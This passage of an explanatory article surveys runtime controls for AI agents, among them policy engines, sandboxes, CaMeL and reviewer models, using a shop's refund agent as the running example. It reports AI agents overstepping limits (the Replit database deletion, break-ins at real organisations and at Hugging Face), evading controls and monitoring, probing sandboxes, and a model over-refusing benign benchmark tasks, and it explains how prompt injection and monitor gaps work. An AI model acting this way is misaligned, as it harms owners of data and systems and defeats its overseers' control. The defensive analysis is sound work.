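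In these tests the approver accepted every expansion, to simulate a careless user. Monotonic confinement offers no protection in that case, so the improvement came from the policies the model wrote. On AgentDojo the starting policy alone cut successful attacks to 2.5%. This is a good result for automatic policies, but it depends on the attacks not manipulating GPT-4o when it updates the policies. A stricter approver would add protection and need a modest amount of the user's attention, since only 6% of the updates on AgentDojo needed approval.

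*AgentSpec* and *Progent* count different things, so the figures below are not a ranking.

| Control and test | Harmful results without the control | With the control | Effect on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, coding agent | 422 programs planned from risky instructions | 275 stopped after review | Not measured |
| AgentSpec, robot | 0–78.57% of dangerous tasks carried out, by type of hazard | 0% | Safe tasks completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26% |
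| Progent, AgentDojo | 39.9% of attacks succeeded | 1.0% | Maintained, according to Shi and colleagues |
| Progent, ASB | 70.3% of attacks succeeded | 3.9% | Maintained, according to Shi and colleagues |

The robot failed at about one in thirteen of the safe tasks it had previously completed. That seems an acceptable loss for avoiding fires and broken laptops, but a badly designed rule can cause far greater losses, as in Yu and colleagues' simulated workplace chat.

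### Microsoft's toolkit and specification

Microsoft has released similar controls as open-source software, and its *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* lists seven packages. The central one, Agent OS, is a policy engine that intercepts each action before it runs and accepts rules in Rego, Cedar or the simpler format YAML. Other packages give agents cryptographic identities, assign them privilege levels, check plugins and collect evidence of compliance.

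Microsoft claims that policy evaluation in Agent OS adds less than 0.1 milliseconds to an action in 99% of cases, but its announcement doesn't describe the test behind that figure. At that speed, the shop's agent would spend much longer waiting for the order database than for the policy check, and longer still waiting for the manager. AgentSpec's checks also took only a few milliseconds, so speed is unlikely to be the deciding factor between policy engines.

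The Agent Control Specification, a newer part of the toolkit, deals with the connection between the policy engine and the agent. Microsoft points out that engines such as Open Policy Agent answer questions about permission but have no concept of an agent's loop. They cannot tell the harness when to ask, which facts to send or what to do with the answer. The specification defines eight points for a check:

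- when the agent starts and when it shuts down
- when a user's input arrives and before the final response leaves
- before and after each call to the model
- before and after each tool call.

At each point, the harness sends the same kind of record, which identifies the point and the item under review, such as a tool's arguments. The record can also include labels on the tool, results from classifiers or reviewer models, and a snapshot of the wider context. The possible verdicts are allow, warn, deny and escalate, and a policy can also remove sensitive text. Under the specification, controls fail closed if the policy or the supporting evidence is unavailable.

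In Microsoft's example, an agent may send email only inside the company. A short configuration file attaches one Rego policy to the check that runs before a tool call. Python programs and JavaScript programs running on Node can use the same file and get the same result. A company with agents built on several frameworks could write the rule once for all of them.

The snapshot is useful because the same permission can be safe at one moment and risky the next. An agent may be allowed to post meeting summaries on Slack, but posting becomes dangerous once it has read a confidential document. The engine has no memory, so the harness has to include the earlier reading in the snapshot. The harness also has to apply the verdict. The specification cannot compensate if a developer forgets to connect a tool. Microsoft describes tests that compare verdicts across programming languages, but neither of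 its announcements reports how many harmful actions the software stops or how many ordinary tasks it disrupts.

### Limits beneath the engine

A policy engine can have a bug, and an agent can find a way to bypass it, so the shop also needs limits that don't depend on the engine. Docker's *Runtime Enforcement, Not Runtime Advice* (2026) divides these into limits on execution, tools and credentials. Docker sells sandboxes for agents, but it acknowledges that controlling only code execution leaves a large gap. An agent can change a customer database through a connected tool without running any code on the local machine.

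Least privilege applies to credentials as well as to rules. The refund agent needs to read orders but not delete them, so its database login should not permit deletion. The payment provider rejects ordinary transfers made with the shop's refund-only key, even if the policy engine allows them.

Short-lived credentials limit the damage further. Many agents hold keys that work all day, even when the agents are idle. The shop could instead obtain a token after each "allow" verdict, valid for five minutes and for one refund of $340 on one order. If the token leaked, a thief could do little with it. The enforcement point should hold the token and keep it out of the prompt, so the agent cannot pay anyone without going through the check.

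A sandbox restricts the code that an agent runs. OpenAI describes its sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud, which carry out a model's actions and limit their effects on the outside world. Network restrictions determine which computers the sandbox can reach. The refund agent needs only the mail server, the order database and the payment provider, so the shop can block everything else. Even an isolated coding agent often has to download software packages, but exceptions need care because each permitted connection is a possible way out of the sandbox.

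Models test these boundaries more as they become more persistent. OpenAI reports that its earlier models would stop and return to the user when they reached a sandbox's limits, while a newer one often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside the sandbox. Progent's default refusal message tells a blocked agent why the call failed and asks it to try other tools or arguments. This helped agents finish legitimate tasks, but it might also encourage a very persistent model to look for gaps in the policy. For serious violations, Progent's options to end the run or ask the user seem safer.

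### The Replit deletion and Anthropic's tests

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted data from a live database during a freeze on changes that existed only as an instruction. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with the agent and had told it to change nothing. The agent still had the same access to the database, so its destructive commands ran.

To enforce the freeze, an enforcement point could have refused every call that changed the database until Lemkin lifted the freeze, or the agent could have had a read-only login. Fortune reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded with automatic separation of development and live databases, better recovery and a planning-only mode for the agent. The separation matters most for preventing a repeat, because an agent without access to the live data cannot delete it, however the agent interprets an instruction.

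Anthropic's tests went wrong at a different level, in the configuration of the evaluation environments. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported Anthropic's disclosure that three models had broken into real organisations during evaluations dating back to April. One model, Mythos 5, produced a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

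This would have been hard to catch by checking each action. The model is supposed to attack targets in a cybersecurity test, so attacks are permitted, and a command that is harmless against a practice target may be a crime against a company. The test relies on its environment to keep the model among the practice targets. A written policy cannot make up for a wrong network setting unless another control compares the destination with the approved targets.

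Teams can test such settings before a model runs. A script inside the sandbox can try to reach an outside address, and the harness can block the run if the script succeeds. This test covers only the routes that the script tries, but software checks those routes before each run, so the team doesn't have to assume they are blocked.

### Training without the live internet

OpenAI tightened its research environments in stages after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. It first paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed each kind of work separately. The company says these measures caused great cost and delay to its research.

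OpenAI also changed the systems around the sandboxes, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). It removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing privileges (access that an account has all the time). It was also strengthening network controls so that breaking into one workload would not automatically open the wider network.

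In October the company went further and ended live internet access during frontier training. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) links the decision to a series of incidents. According to *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026), the models now use a stored version of the web. A model can still learn how to search and read from stored pages, but nothing it does to the copy affects the real site.

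OpenAI kept this position in *Managing frontier AI risk*, its policy statement of 18 November 2026. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the statement, the company concluded from the Hugging Face break-in that sandboxes alone cannot contain highly capable models. Its training environments now combine low-permission sandboxes with virtual machines and separate network and cloud boundaries. OpenAI also disclosed in the statement that a model in training bypassed network isolation in September.

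OpenAI used its strongest models to attack the new boundaries. The findings in its *Securing our frontier model training environment* include escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between supposedly isolated tasks. OpenAI reported these results itself, and they support its decision to use several layers, because the tests got through individual ones.

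The ban on live access covers training and evaluation, when a model may not have finished its safety training. OpenAI's employees can later give models access to the wider internet, Slack and internal code, and the company then relies more on alignment and real-time monitoring. The shop's refund agent also needs live access rather than a stored copy of the mailbox, because it has to answer today's customers and pay their refunds. For most deployed agents, a short list of permitted connections is the closest practical equivalent to the ban.

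### What a check before the action misses

A control on tool calls, such as Progent, works only if every call passes through the enforcement point. A developer in a hurry may connect a new tool without routing it through that point, or an agent may find a forgotten key and use it from a script. If a payment provider, for example, accepts only credentials that the enforcement point holds, calls that bypass the check fail. Otherwise they succeed and leave no entry in the policy engine's log.

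Free-form code is hard to check even when the enforcement point sees it. A refund call has an amount that software can compare with $200, but a coding agent's main tool takes a whole program as its argument. AgentSpec's predicates search the program's text for signs of danger, such as a command that deletes files or a web address that is not on an approved list. Wang and colleagues consider this a sufficient initial safeguard and say tracing how data moves through the program would make it more accurate.

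Such searches find only the risks that the rule writer anticipated. When Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write the rules, they caught 87.26% of the risky code in the test cases. Some of the misses involved sensitive files that were similar to those in the examples but not among them. Better analysis would help, but Rice's theorem implies that no method can correctly predict for every possible program whether it will do something harmful. Companies can avoid much of this problem by giving agents narrow tools, such as one that issues a refund, instead of one that runs any database command. If an agent does need to run code, a sandbox limits the damage without requiring any analysis of the program.

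Other harmful actions comply with the rules. If a fraudster claims that a $190 coat arrived torn, the policy engine allows the refund because it is below the shop's limit. Shi and colleagues exclude such attacks from Progent's scope, giving the example of a seller who tricks an agent into favouring the seller's product over other valid options. Progent also does nothing about harmful text in the agent's answers, because they are not tool calls.

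*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes the same criticism of Progent's focus on tool calls. It adds that the guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that hostile text in a tool's results may lead the update mechanism to loosen the rules. The solver addresses this last problem if somebody reviews the expansions, but not if the approver accepts everything, as in the main benchmark tests. Any check on a single call may also miss harm that emerges over many steps.

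Some actions start out safe and become dangerous while they are running. A robot may need a minute to carry a pan across a kitchen, for example, and someone may step in its way. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, simulated robots whose conditions changed during a task. In 1,000 randomised trials, their system intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions before they ran, and other methods that checked actions in advance did equally well. However, the comparison systems detected none of the violations that arose during execution, while a component that kept monitoring the robot detected 61.3%. The share of cases in which the robot continued unsafely fell from 100% to 22.2%.

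## Rules about sequences of actions

The refund agent may issue any refund of up to $200 without asking. Suppose a fraudster sends fifty plausible emails in one day, and the agent pays fifty refunds of $200 to the same account. The policy engine checks each refund separately and allows it because it is within the limit. The shop loses $10,000, even though every decision in the log followed the rule.

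*Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent with limits of $100 per purchase and $250 per day that makes three $90 purchases in one day. Each purchase is within the $100 limit, but the $270 total exceeds the daily limit. The paper calls this a cumulative sum violation. Software can detect it only by keeping a running total.

### A limit on the running total

Suppose the shop decides that no account may receive more than $500 in any 24 hours without a manager's approval. Before each refund, the harness looks up how much the account has already received and sends the figure to the policy engine as `paid_24h`. These blocks replace the three earlier verdicts:

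```rego
routine if {
    input.amount <= 200
    input.paid_24h + input.amount <= 500
}

verdict := "allow" if {
    input.tool == "issue_refund"
    routine
}

verdict := "allow" if {
    input.tool == "issue_refund"
    not routine
    manager_approved
}

verdict := "escalate" if {
    input.tool == "issue_refund"
    not routine
    not manager_approved
}
```

The new rule stops the agent at the third refund:

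| Refund | Already paid to the account | Total with this refund | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $200 | Allow |
| 2 | $200 | $400 | Allow |
| 3 | $400 | $600 | Escalate |

The other 47 refunds of $200 would also wait for a manager. If the harness does not send the total, the engine cannot confirm that a refund is routine, so it escalates the refund.

A fraudster with fifty accounts could still collect $10,000, so the shop also needs a limit on the total refunds its agents pay. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) includes a similar sample rule, which blocks any transfer that would push a team's combined total for the past 24 hours above $1,000.

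The choice between a calendar period and a rolling one also matters. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a gateway that limits employees' spending on AI models with daily, weekly and monthly counters tied to the calendar. If the shop used a daily counter like this, an account could receive $500 just before midnight and another $500 just after. The totals in *AESP* (2026), a proposed economic protocol for agents, cover a rolling period, as the shop's rule does.

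### Policies on paths

Kaptein and colleagues offer a general framework for rules about sequences of actions. They call the trajectory of one task a path, written P = (s₁, …, sₙ). Each step has an input, an output and a type, which is a call to a language model, a call to a tool, or a delegation to another agent.

A policy is a function that the policy engine evaluates before the agent's next action:

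π(A, Pᵢ, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

| Input | Meaning | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent's identity and registered details | The refund agent, its owner and its purpose |
| Pᵢ | The steps so far in this task | It read an email and looked up an order |
| s\* | The proposed action and its arguments | Refund $200 to this account |
| Σ | Facts shared across all agents and tasks | The account received $400 today |

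The function returns the probability that the action would violate the policy. It must return the same result for the same inputs, so that an auditor can reproduce a decision from the log.

For the shop's new rule, the function returns 1 if the refund would take the account's total above $500 and 0 otherwise. If the agent treats each of the fifty emails as a separate task, each path contains only one refund. The running total must therefore come from Σ, because an engine that stored only the current task's history would not detect the fraud.

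Other policies return values in between. One example scores an attempt to send data outside the organisation based on the most sensitive data the agent has accessed so far. If that data is rated 3 out of 5 for sensitivity, the score is 0.6.

The framework treats ordinary access control as a special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action, and ignores the path, the arguments and the shared facts. The paper's abstract also lists prompt instructions as a special case, but the detailed discussion contradicts this, because an instruction never evaluates a path. Human approval is a step in the path, and a policy can require it before certain actions.

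The engine combines the scores of all its policies into one:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₖ)

Depending on v, it lets the action pass, steers the agent (for example by asking a person) or blocks the action and ends the task. The organisation tries to get as much useful work as possible from its agents while keeping the expected number of violations below a budget, B.

Kaptein and colleagues expect the checks to take little time compared with the model's calls, but their paper is conceptual and gives no measurements. The reference implementation they describe, a product from Kyvvu, treats the scores as measures of severity because nobody has yet compared them with actual violation rates at scale. Until someone does, a budget of 0.1 violations has no dependable meaning. The formula for v also gives the true probability of a violation only if the policies fail independently, which is unlikely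 when several react to the same email.

### What a monitor can enforce

A monitor that can only watch an agent and stop it cannot enforce some rules about sequences of actions. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) studied mechanisms that observe each step of a program and halt it before a step that would break a policy. He proved that they can enforce only safety properties, which are rules of the form "this never happens".

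Such a mechanism can observe only what the program has done so far, so it needs rules for which a violation occurs at a definite step and cannot be undone by later actions. If a finite run τ breaks such a rule, then τ followed by any continuation σ must break it too.

Schneider's example is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". It changes state when the program reads a file, and then halts the program if it tries to send a message. The shop's $500 limit is also a safety property, because once the agent exceeds it without approval, no later action can undo the violation.

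Now suppose the shop promises that every customer who returns an item will eventually get a refund. If the agent hasn't paid a customer yet, it may still do so tomorrow, so the monitor can never report the promise as broken. Halting the agent would only prevent the refund. Computer scientists call such promises liveness properties.

A deadline sets a definite point at which the promise is broken, so "Every refund within 14 days" counts as a safety property. But Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, show that a monitor still cannot enforce it. They separate the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time. A monitor can block logins for three minutes after a failed attempt because it controls the logins, but it has no action to block when the fourteenth day ends without a refund.

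*On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (2018) describes earlier work on more powerful monitors, which can also suppress a program's actions or insert new ones and so enforce some liveness properties. At the shop, a scheduled program could pay any outstanding refund on day 13, whatever the agent was doing. A simpler version would alert an employee on day 10.

Schneider also points out that enforcing a stricter policy enforces the original one as well. Kaptein and colleagues therefore slightly overstate their case when they claim that access restrictions cannot enforce a rule that depends on earlier steps. A shop that doesn't want its agent to send outside email after reading confidential data could remove the agent's access to outside email altogether. This would prevent every violation but also block all harmless outside emails, so a rule that depends on earlier steps is valuable mainly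 because it blocks less.

### Following data from its source

Information-flow rules restrict where data may go based on where it came from. Strictly speaking, Schneider's monitors can't enforce these rules either. Knowing whether a secret influenced an email requires knowing whether a different secret would have led to a different email, and a monitor can't determine that from a single run. Practical systems instead enforce a stricter rule by attaching labels to data, copying the labels to anything derived from it, and checking them before each action.

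CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, applies this method to AI agents. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL divides the work between two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls, but never sees emails, web pages or other untrusted content. A quarantined model extracts facts from that content, but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program and tracks the labels.

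Suppose a manager asks the agent to refund order A-1047 to the account that the customer gives in an email. The privileged model might write this program:

```python
email = read_email(order="A-1047")
account = quarantined_model("Find the account for the refund", email)
issue_refund(order="A-1047", amount=340, to=account)
```

If the email contains a hidden instruction to send out the customer list, nothing happens, because the program has no such step and the model that wrote it never read the email. A hidden instruction could still make the quarantined model return an attacker's account number. But the interpreter has labelled `account` as coming from an email, and the shop can write a policy that only accepts account numbers from its order database. CaMeL would check this policy before making the refund and block the refund.

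Labels also record who may read each value, so a policy can keep internal notes out of messages to customers. But CaMeL would also refuse the refund if an honest customer had changed banks and given a new account number.

CaMeL protects a single agent, but the protection can fail when agents delegate to one another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that one agent could include untrusted text in its request to another, which then treated the text as a trusted instruction. The paper's successor to CaMeL, multi-CaMeL, sends the instructions in each request through one channel and anything derived from a tool's output, with its labels attached, through another. The receiving agent's privileged model sees only the instructions.

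### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark with comparable task performance. Later experiments show larger performance losses. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, without attacks, and it completed 49. Its policies blocked the plan in at least 17 of the others, and in 22 the plan ran but didn't do what the user wanted. The researchers did not run the model without CaMeL, so some of those 22 tasks may have been too hard for the model itself.

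Peters-Gill and colleagues did make that comparison. They divided AgentDojo's tools among teams of agents and measured the share of ordinary tasks that each team completed:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
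| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 tasks, perhaps because the benchmark looks like an attack, so its figures cover only the other 45. On a second benchmark, about managing industrial equipment, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the task completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered the average rate by another 3.2 points.

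Peters-Gill and colleagues call the further loss from multi-CaMeL modest, which is fair for Claude Fable 5 but not for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which each lost more than 13 further points in the table above. Ilia Shumailov, a member of the team, also helped create CaMeL.

In return, the share of successful attacks fell from an average of 12.9% to 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and to zero with multi-CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so on this benchmark CaMeL reduced the number of tasks it completed without measurably improving security. But the benchmark used a fixed set of attacks, and the researchers note that attackers who adapt their methods have succeeded against every frontier model in large-scale tests.

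Most of the lost tasks failed because the privileged model has to write the whole program before it sees any data. When a tool's result shows that another step is needed, an ordinary agent can add it, but a CaMeL agent can follow only the branches already in its program. The experiments also ran without any policies on the labels. A company that added some, such as the shop's rule on account numbers, would probably lose more tasks.

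Software can examine a program written in advance before it runs, though. Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT, another successor to CaMeL, maps every route the program could take and checks each one against rules about order and time. One of their rules for a security team requires that any incident ticket the agent opens is later resolved or escalated. Schneider's monitors cannot enforce such a rule, but CaMeLoT can reject a program that has a route on which the ticket stays open. It then shows the model that route and prompts it to repair the program.

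In a test with seven such rules and an unsafe plan for each, CaMeLoT caught all seven plans and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose rules that go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the result shows that CaMeLoT works on these plans but gives little evidence of how often it would help in practice. CaMeLoT also checks only that the program calls the tool that resolves a ticket, so a plan can pass the check and still leave the ticket open if the tool fails.

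### A long-running model at OpenAI

The controls so far depend on someone knowing in advance which total, order of steps or flow of data to forbid. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model that got past controls on individual actions in a way the company's existing evaluations had not covered. OpenAI had designed the model to work alone for very long periods and was testing it in limited internal use.

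In one case, the model tried to obtain solutions that other systems had privately submitted for a problem. When a control blocked it, it worked around the control through steps that each looked acceptable, although OpenAI would not have approved the outcome. The model wrote in its reasoning and in its comments to the user that it was circumventing the control. A check on single actions missed this, but someone reading the whole trajectory could have noticed it.

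In March, Kaptein and colleagues assumed that current agents do not plan around the controls on them, but warned that this assumption was fragile. OpenAI's account suggests that it no longer holds for the most persistent models.

OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory as it develops. The monitor looks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue after a false alarm. OpenAI also made long sessions easier for users to inspect, built new evaluations from the incidents and trained the model to remember its instructions for longer.

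The company tested the changes by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions and missed only low-severity ones, but it gives no numbers. The replays were also inexact, since the model did not always try the same thing again.

OpenAI then restored limited access and says it has seen no serious circumvention in the weeks since. That is encouraging, but the monitor may have missed some. The model in this case was easier to catch because its output described what it was doing. OpenAI also says it deliberately made the first version of the safeguards conservative and has been tuning them to interrupt users less.

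### Stored state and shared limits

A rule about sequences needs a record of what has already happened. Kaptein and colleagues suggest storing a short summary for each task, such as the number of steps, whether a person has approved anything, and the highest sensitivity of any data accessed. The policy engine can update this summary after each step without rereading the earlier ones. The summary has to include everything the policies need, so a new policy may require data that nobody has been collecting. The record also needs protection from the agent, which could get past a limit on a running total by resetting it.

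Agents that share a limit can exceed it by acting at the same time. Suppose an account has received $200 in refunds today and two agents each propose another $200 refund. Each check finds a total of $400 and allows the refund, so the account ends up with $600. The engine can prevent this by reserving the amount as part of the check, before either agent pays. *AESP* counts outstanding reservations towards its limits. Kyvvu's product lets the shared record lag slightly behind events, and Kaptein and colleagues admit that it may therefore miss violations when many agents are active at once.

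A company can also divide the limit in advance. In *Concordat* (2026), a software library for agents, an agent that delegates work transfers part of its budget to the other agent, so they cannot both spend the same money. An early version accepted negative amounts, which let an agent increase its own budget by delegating. The developers fixed this in the next version.

Some budgets don't cap combined spending. *AIP* (2026), a proposed identity system for agents, puts a spending limit in the token that one agent gives another. Each token has its own limit and no running balance, so ten tokens with 50-cent limits could permit $5 of spending unless other software adds up the total.

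Another timing problem arises when the cost of an action is unknown in advance. The shop knows the size of a refund before paying it, but the cost of a call to a language model depends on how much the model writes. *Agent Contracts* (2026) points out that a running budget can stop later calls but cannot prevent one expensive call from exceeding it. *Concordat* reduces this risk by capping the length of each response at the number of tokens (the units of text that models process) left in the budget.

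### Rules that are hard to predict

With a running total, a $200 refund can go through in the morning, while another for the same amount needs a manager's approval in the afternoon. An honest customer who returns three $180 coats will also reach the shop's limit, and if the customer complains, the employee who responds needs to see the earlier refunds to explain the delay.

Adding rules makes the results harder to foresee. In Kaptein and colleagues' formula, ten policies that each give an action a score of 0.1 produce a combined score of 0.65, so the engine might block an action that no single policy treats as a serious risk. *AESP* has the opposite problem. It approves a payment if any one of an agent's policies permits it, so adding a policy can only widen what the agent may do. In *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale*, a new limit also counts money spent earlier in the same period,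 so a monthly limit introduced on the 20th can block someone immediately.

Tests therefore need to cover whole sequences of calls as well as single calls. For the $500 limit, the shop should test two refunds followed by a third, two agents issuing refunds at the same time, and a refund just after the 24 hours have passed. Replays and a log-only stage also help, but Kaptein and colleagues say tools for finding unwanted interactions among large sets of policies do not exist yet.

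Hard limits can also block a lot of work. In an experiment reported in *APEX* (2026), a spending policy reduced what agents paid for online services by 27.3%, but only 52.8% of their requests succeeded. The paper describes the refusals as intentional, since those requests would have exceeded the budget. The policy's value depends on how many of the refused requests were useful.

The shop would face the same question if it limited its total refunds to $5,000 a day. On a busy day, refunds to customers who wrote in the morning would use up the limit, and customers who wrote in the evening would have to wait, however strong their claims. Kaptein and colleagues let each organisation decide which tasks come first when a shared budget runs out.

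## Reviewer models and human approval

The shop's policy engine cannot catch the fraudulent claim about the $190 coat. The shop needs a reviewer model or a person to judge it, because that means looking at the photo, the wording of the email and the customer's earlier returns.

### What a reviewer model reads

A reviewer model usually reads the task, the proposed action and some recent history. In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer through its screen, the reviewer receives the user's instruction, the current state of the screen and the agent's proposed action. It labels the action as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe, and explains any refusal in a sentence or two.

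Seeing more of an agent's history can make a reviewer model's decisions worse. In the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a reviewer model replaces most requests for the user's approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this reviewer gets only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's explanations, which might lead the reviewer to a bad decision, and tool results, where attackers can hide instructions.

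Anthropic also tested other combinations of inputs. When it restored the stripped text, the reviewer got worse at catching agents that exceeded their instructions. When the reviewer received only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had clearly asked for.

This design would not suit the shop, because customers' emails reach the refund agent through a tool. The reviewer must read the email to judge the claim, but it may then follow an instruction hidden in it. The shop could limit the damage by giving its reviewer no tools and accepting only a verdict from it.

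Sometimes a reviewer can't tell from the text of an action what it will do, however much history comes with it. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of `make clean`, which programmers use to delete temporary files. A file in the project determines what the command deletes, so it can remove temporary files in one project and all the source code in another.

The Caper system runs each command in a sandbox without network access and gives the reviewer a short report of what changed. If the reviewer rejects the command, Caper restores the earlier state. The method works for local files but not for refunds, since the sandbox cannot reverse a payment.

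### Instructions

Auto mode's instructions have one fixed part and three that a company can edit. The fixed part tells the reviewer to judge an action by its real effect rather than its wording, and to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised. For example, a user's request to clean up some branches (parallel versions of a project) does not authorise deleting them in bulk. The editable parts list the systems the company trusts, more than twenty kinds of action to block, and exceptions such as installing software the project already declares.

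Examples help with borderline cases. According to IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent*, the testing company Scale AI starts each project by listing about 15 categories of harm, with safe, bad and borderline examples of each. The shop could do the same with old refund claims, such as a torn seam with a clear photo, a claim without a photo, and a third torn coat from one customer in a month. The shop should also say which rule takes precedence when two conflict, or the reviewer will have to choose.

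General instructions can leave gaps in what a reviewer model blocks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* reports that two agents weakened safety monitoring during ordinary engineering work at OpenAI. The company already required all internal use of its Codex coding agent to go through Auto-review, its own reviewer, which it expected to block attempts to get around security measures. After these episodes, it added specific instructions about monitoring.

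### From a score to a block

Some reviewers return a label, and others return a score that software compares with a threshold. Suppose the shop's reviewer rates each refund claim from 0 (surely honest) to 1 (surely fraudulent). The shop might pay claims below 0.3, send those between 0.3 and 0.8 to a manager, and refuse the rest. Lowering the thresholds would catch more fraud but delay more honest customers.

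The threshold for allowing or denying an action can be set outside the reviewer. IT-Online's *Check Point announces integration with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes a product in which the security company Check Point supplies detectors for prompt injection, leaks of sensitive data and harmful content. AWS's policy engine turns their results into "allow" or "deny" under the customer's policy. The detectors can still be wrong, but the customer controls how each result is handled and can change this without retraining a model.

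Auto mode sets its threshold through the prompt. In the first stage, the reviewer answers yes or no without reasoning and has instructions to err towards blocking. If it flags an action, the same model looks again and reasons step by step. Anthropic measured both stages on three sets of cases:

| Cases | Real or synthetic | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's employees | Real | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
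| 52 actions that went beyond the user's request | Real | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 attempts to send data outside | Synthetic | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed most of the false positives but also increased the number of dangerous actions that got through. OpenAI made a similar tradeoff when it trained a model to review code. It accepted lower recall because people bypass a system that is slow or raises too many false alarms.

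Anthropic calls the 17% the honest number, but it is based on only 52 cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it took a request to clean up a piece of work as consent to overwrite the project's history.

### Three designs

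Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails let developers script what a chatbot could discuss, and Meta's Llama Guard labelled prompts and replies as safe or unsafe. Both came out in 2023, when most language models were used only for conversation, and neither suits agents well. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) reports that Llama Guard rejected 47.2% of the harmless prompts in AgentHarm, a synthetic benchmark of agent tasks. The researchers considered it too cautious to include in their main tests.

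Llama Guard's closest successors are small trained classifiers, and *HASTE* (2026) describes several. Qwen3Guard, like Llama Guard, classifies prompts and responses, and it supports many languages. Safiron instead checks an agent's planned actions for risks, and TS-Guard evaluates each tool call. LlamaFirewall, a later package from Meta, combines a classifier for prompt injection with a check on the agent's reasoning and a scanner for insecure code.

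A general model with a written policy is more flexible, because changing the policy only means editing text. Auto mode launched with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its reviewer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes OpenAI's equivalent, which used GPT-5.4 Thinking with little reasoning. In the paper's tests, more capable models were better at recognising both risks and what the user wanted. OpenAI also offers gpt-oss-safeguard, a smaller model trained to apply whatever policy a developer supplies.

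ShieldAgent and GuardAgent, two research systems from 2025, base the reviewer's reasoning on explicit rules. GuardAgent turns a safety requirement into a plan, then into code that checks the agent's action. ShieldAgent extracts rules from policy documents and checks the action against those that apply. An auditor can see which rule led to a refusal, but the method still depends on a model to interpret the documents correctly.

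Reviewers and explicit rules can disagree, and either may be wrong. *LEANGUARD* (2026) enforced a formal policy on simulated service agents and also used a judge model to look for violations. The judge flagged 88 episodes in which the formal policy had allowed every call. In 18 of them, it flagged the agent for activating roaming on a phone line, despite reliable records that the line was abroad. Other flags revealed a real gap, because they concerned requirements that nobody had put into the formal policy.

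### Auto-review and the companies' own tests

Auto-review has less to judge than auto mode because most of an agent's work stays inside the Codex sandbox. The agent requests approval to act outside it, such as to contact a website. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, a separate agent then answers in place of the user. Auto-review does not change the sandbox's limits.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and rejected seven. After four of the rejections the agent found a safer route, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Without the reviewer, the agent would have interrupted someone for all 720 requests.

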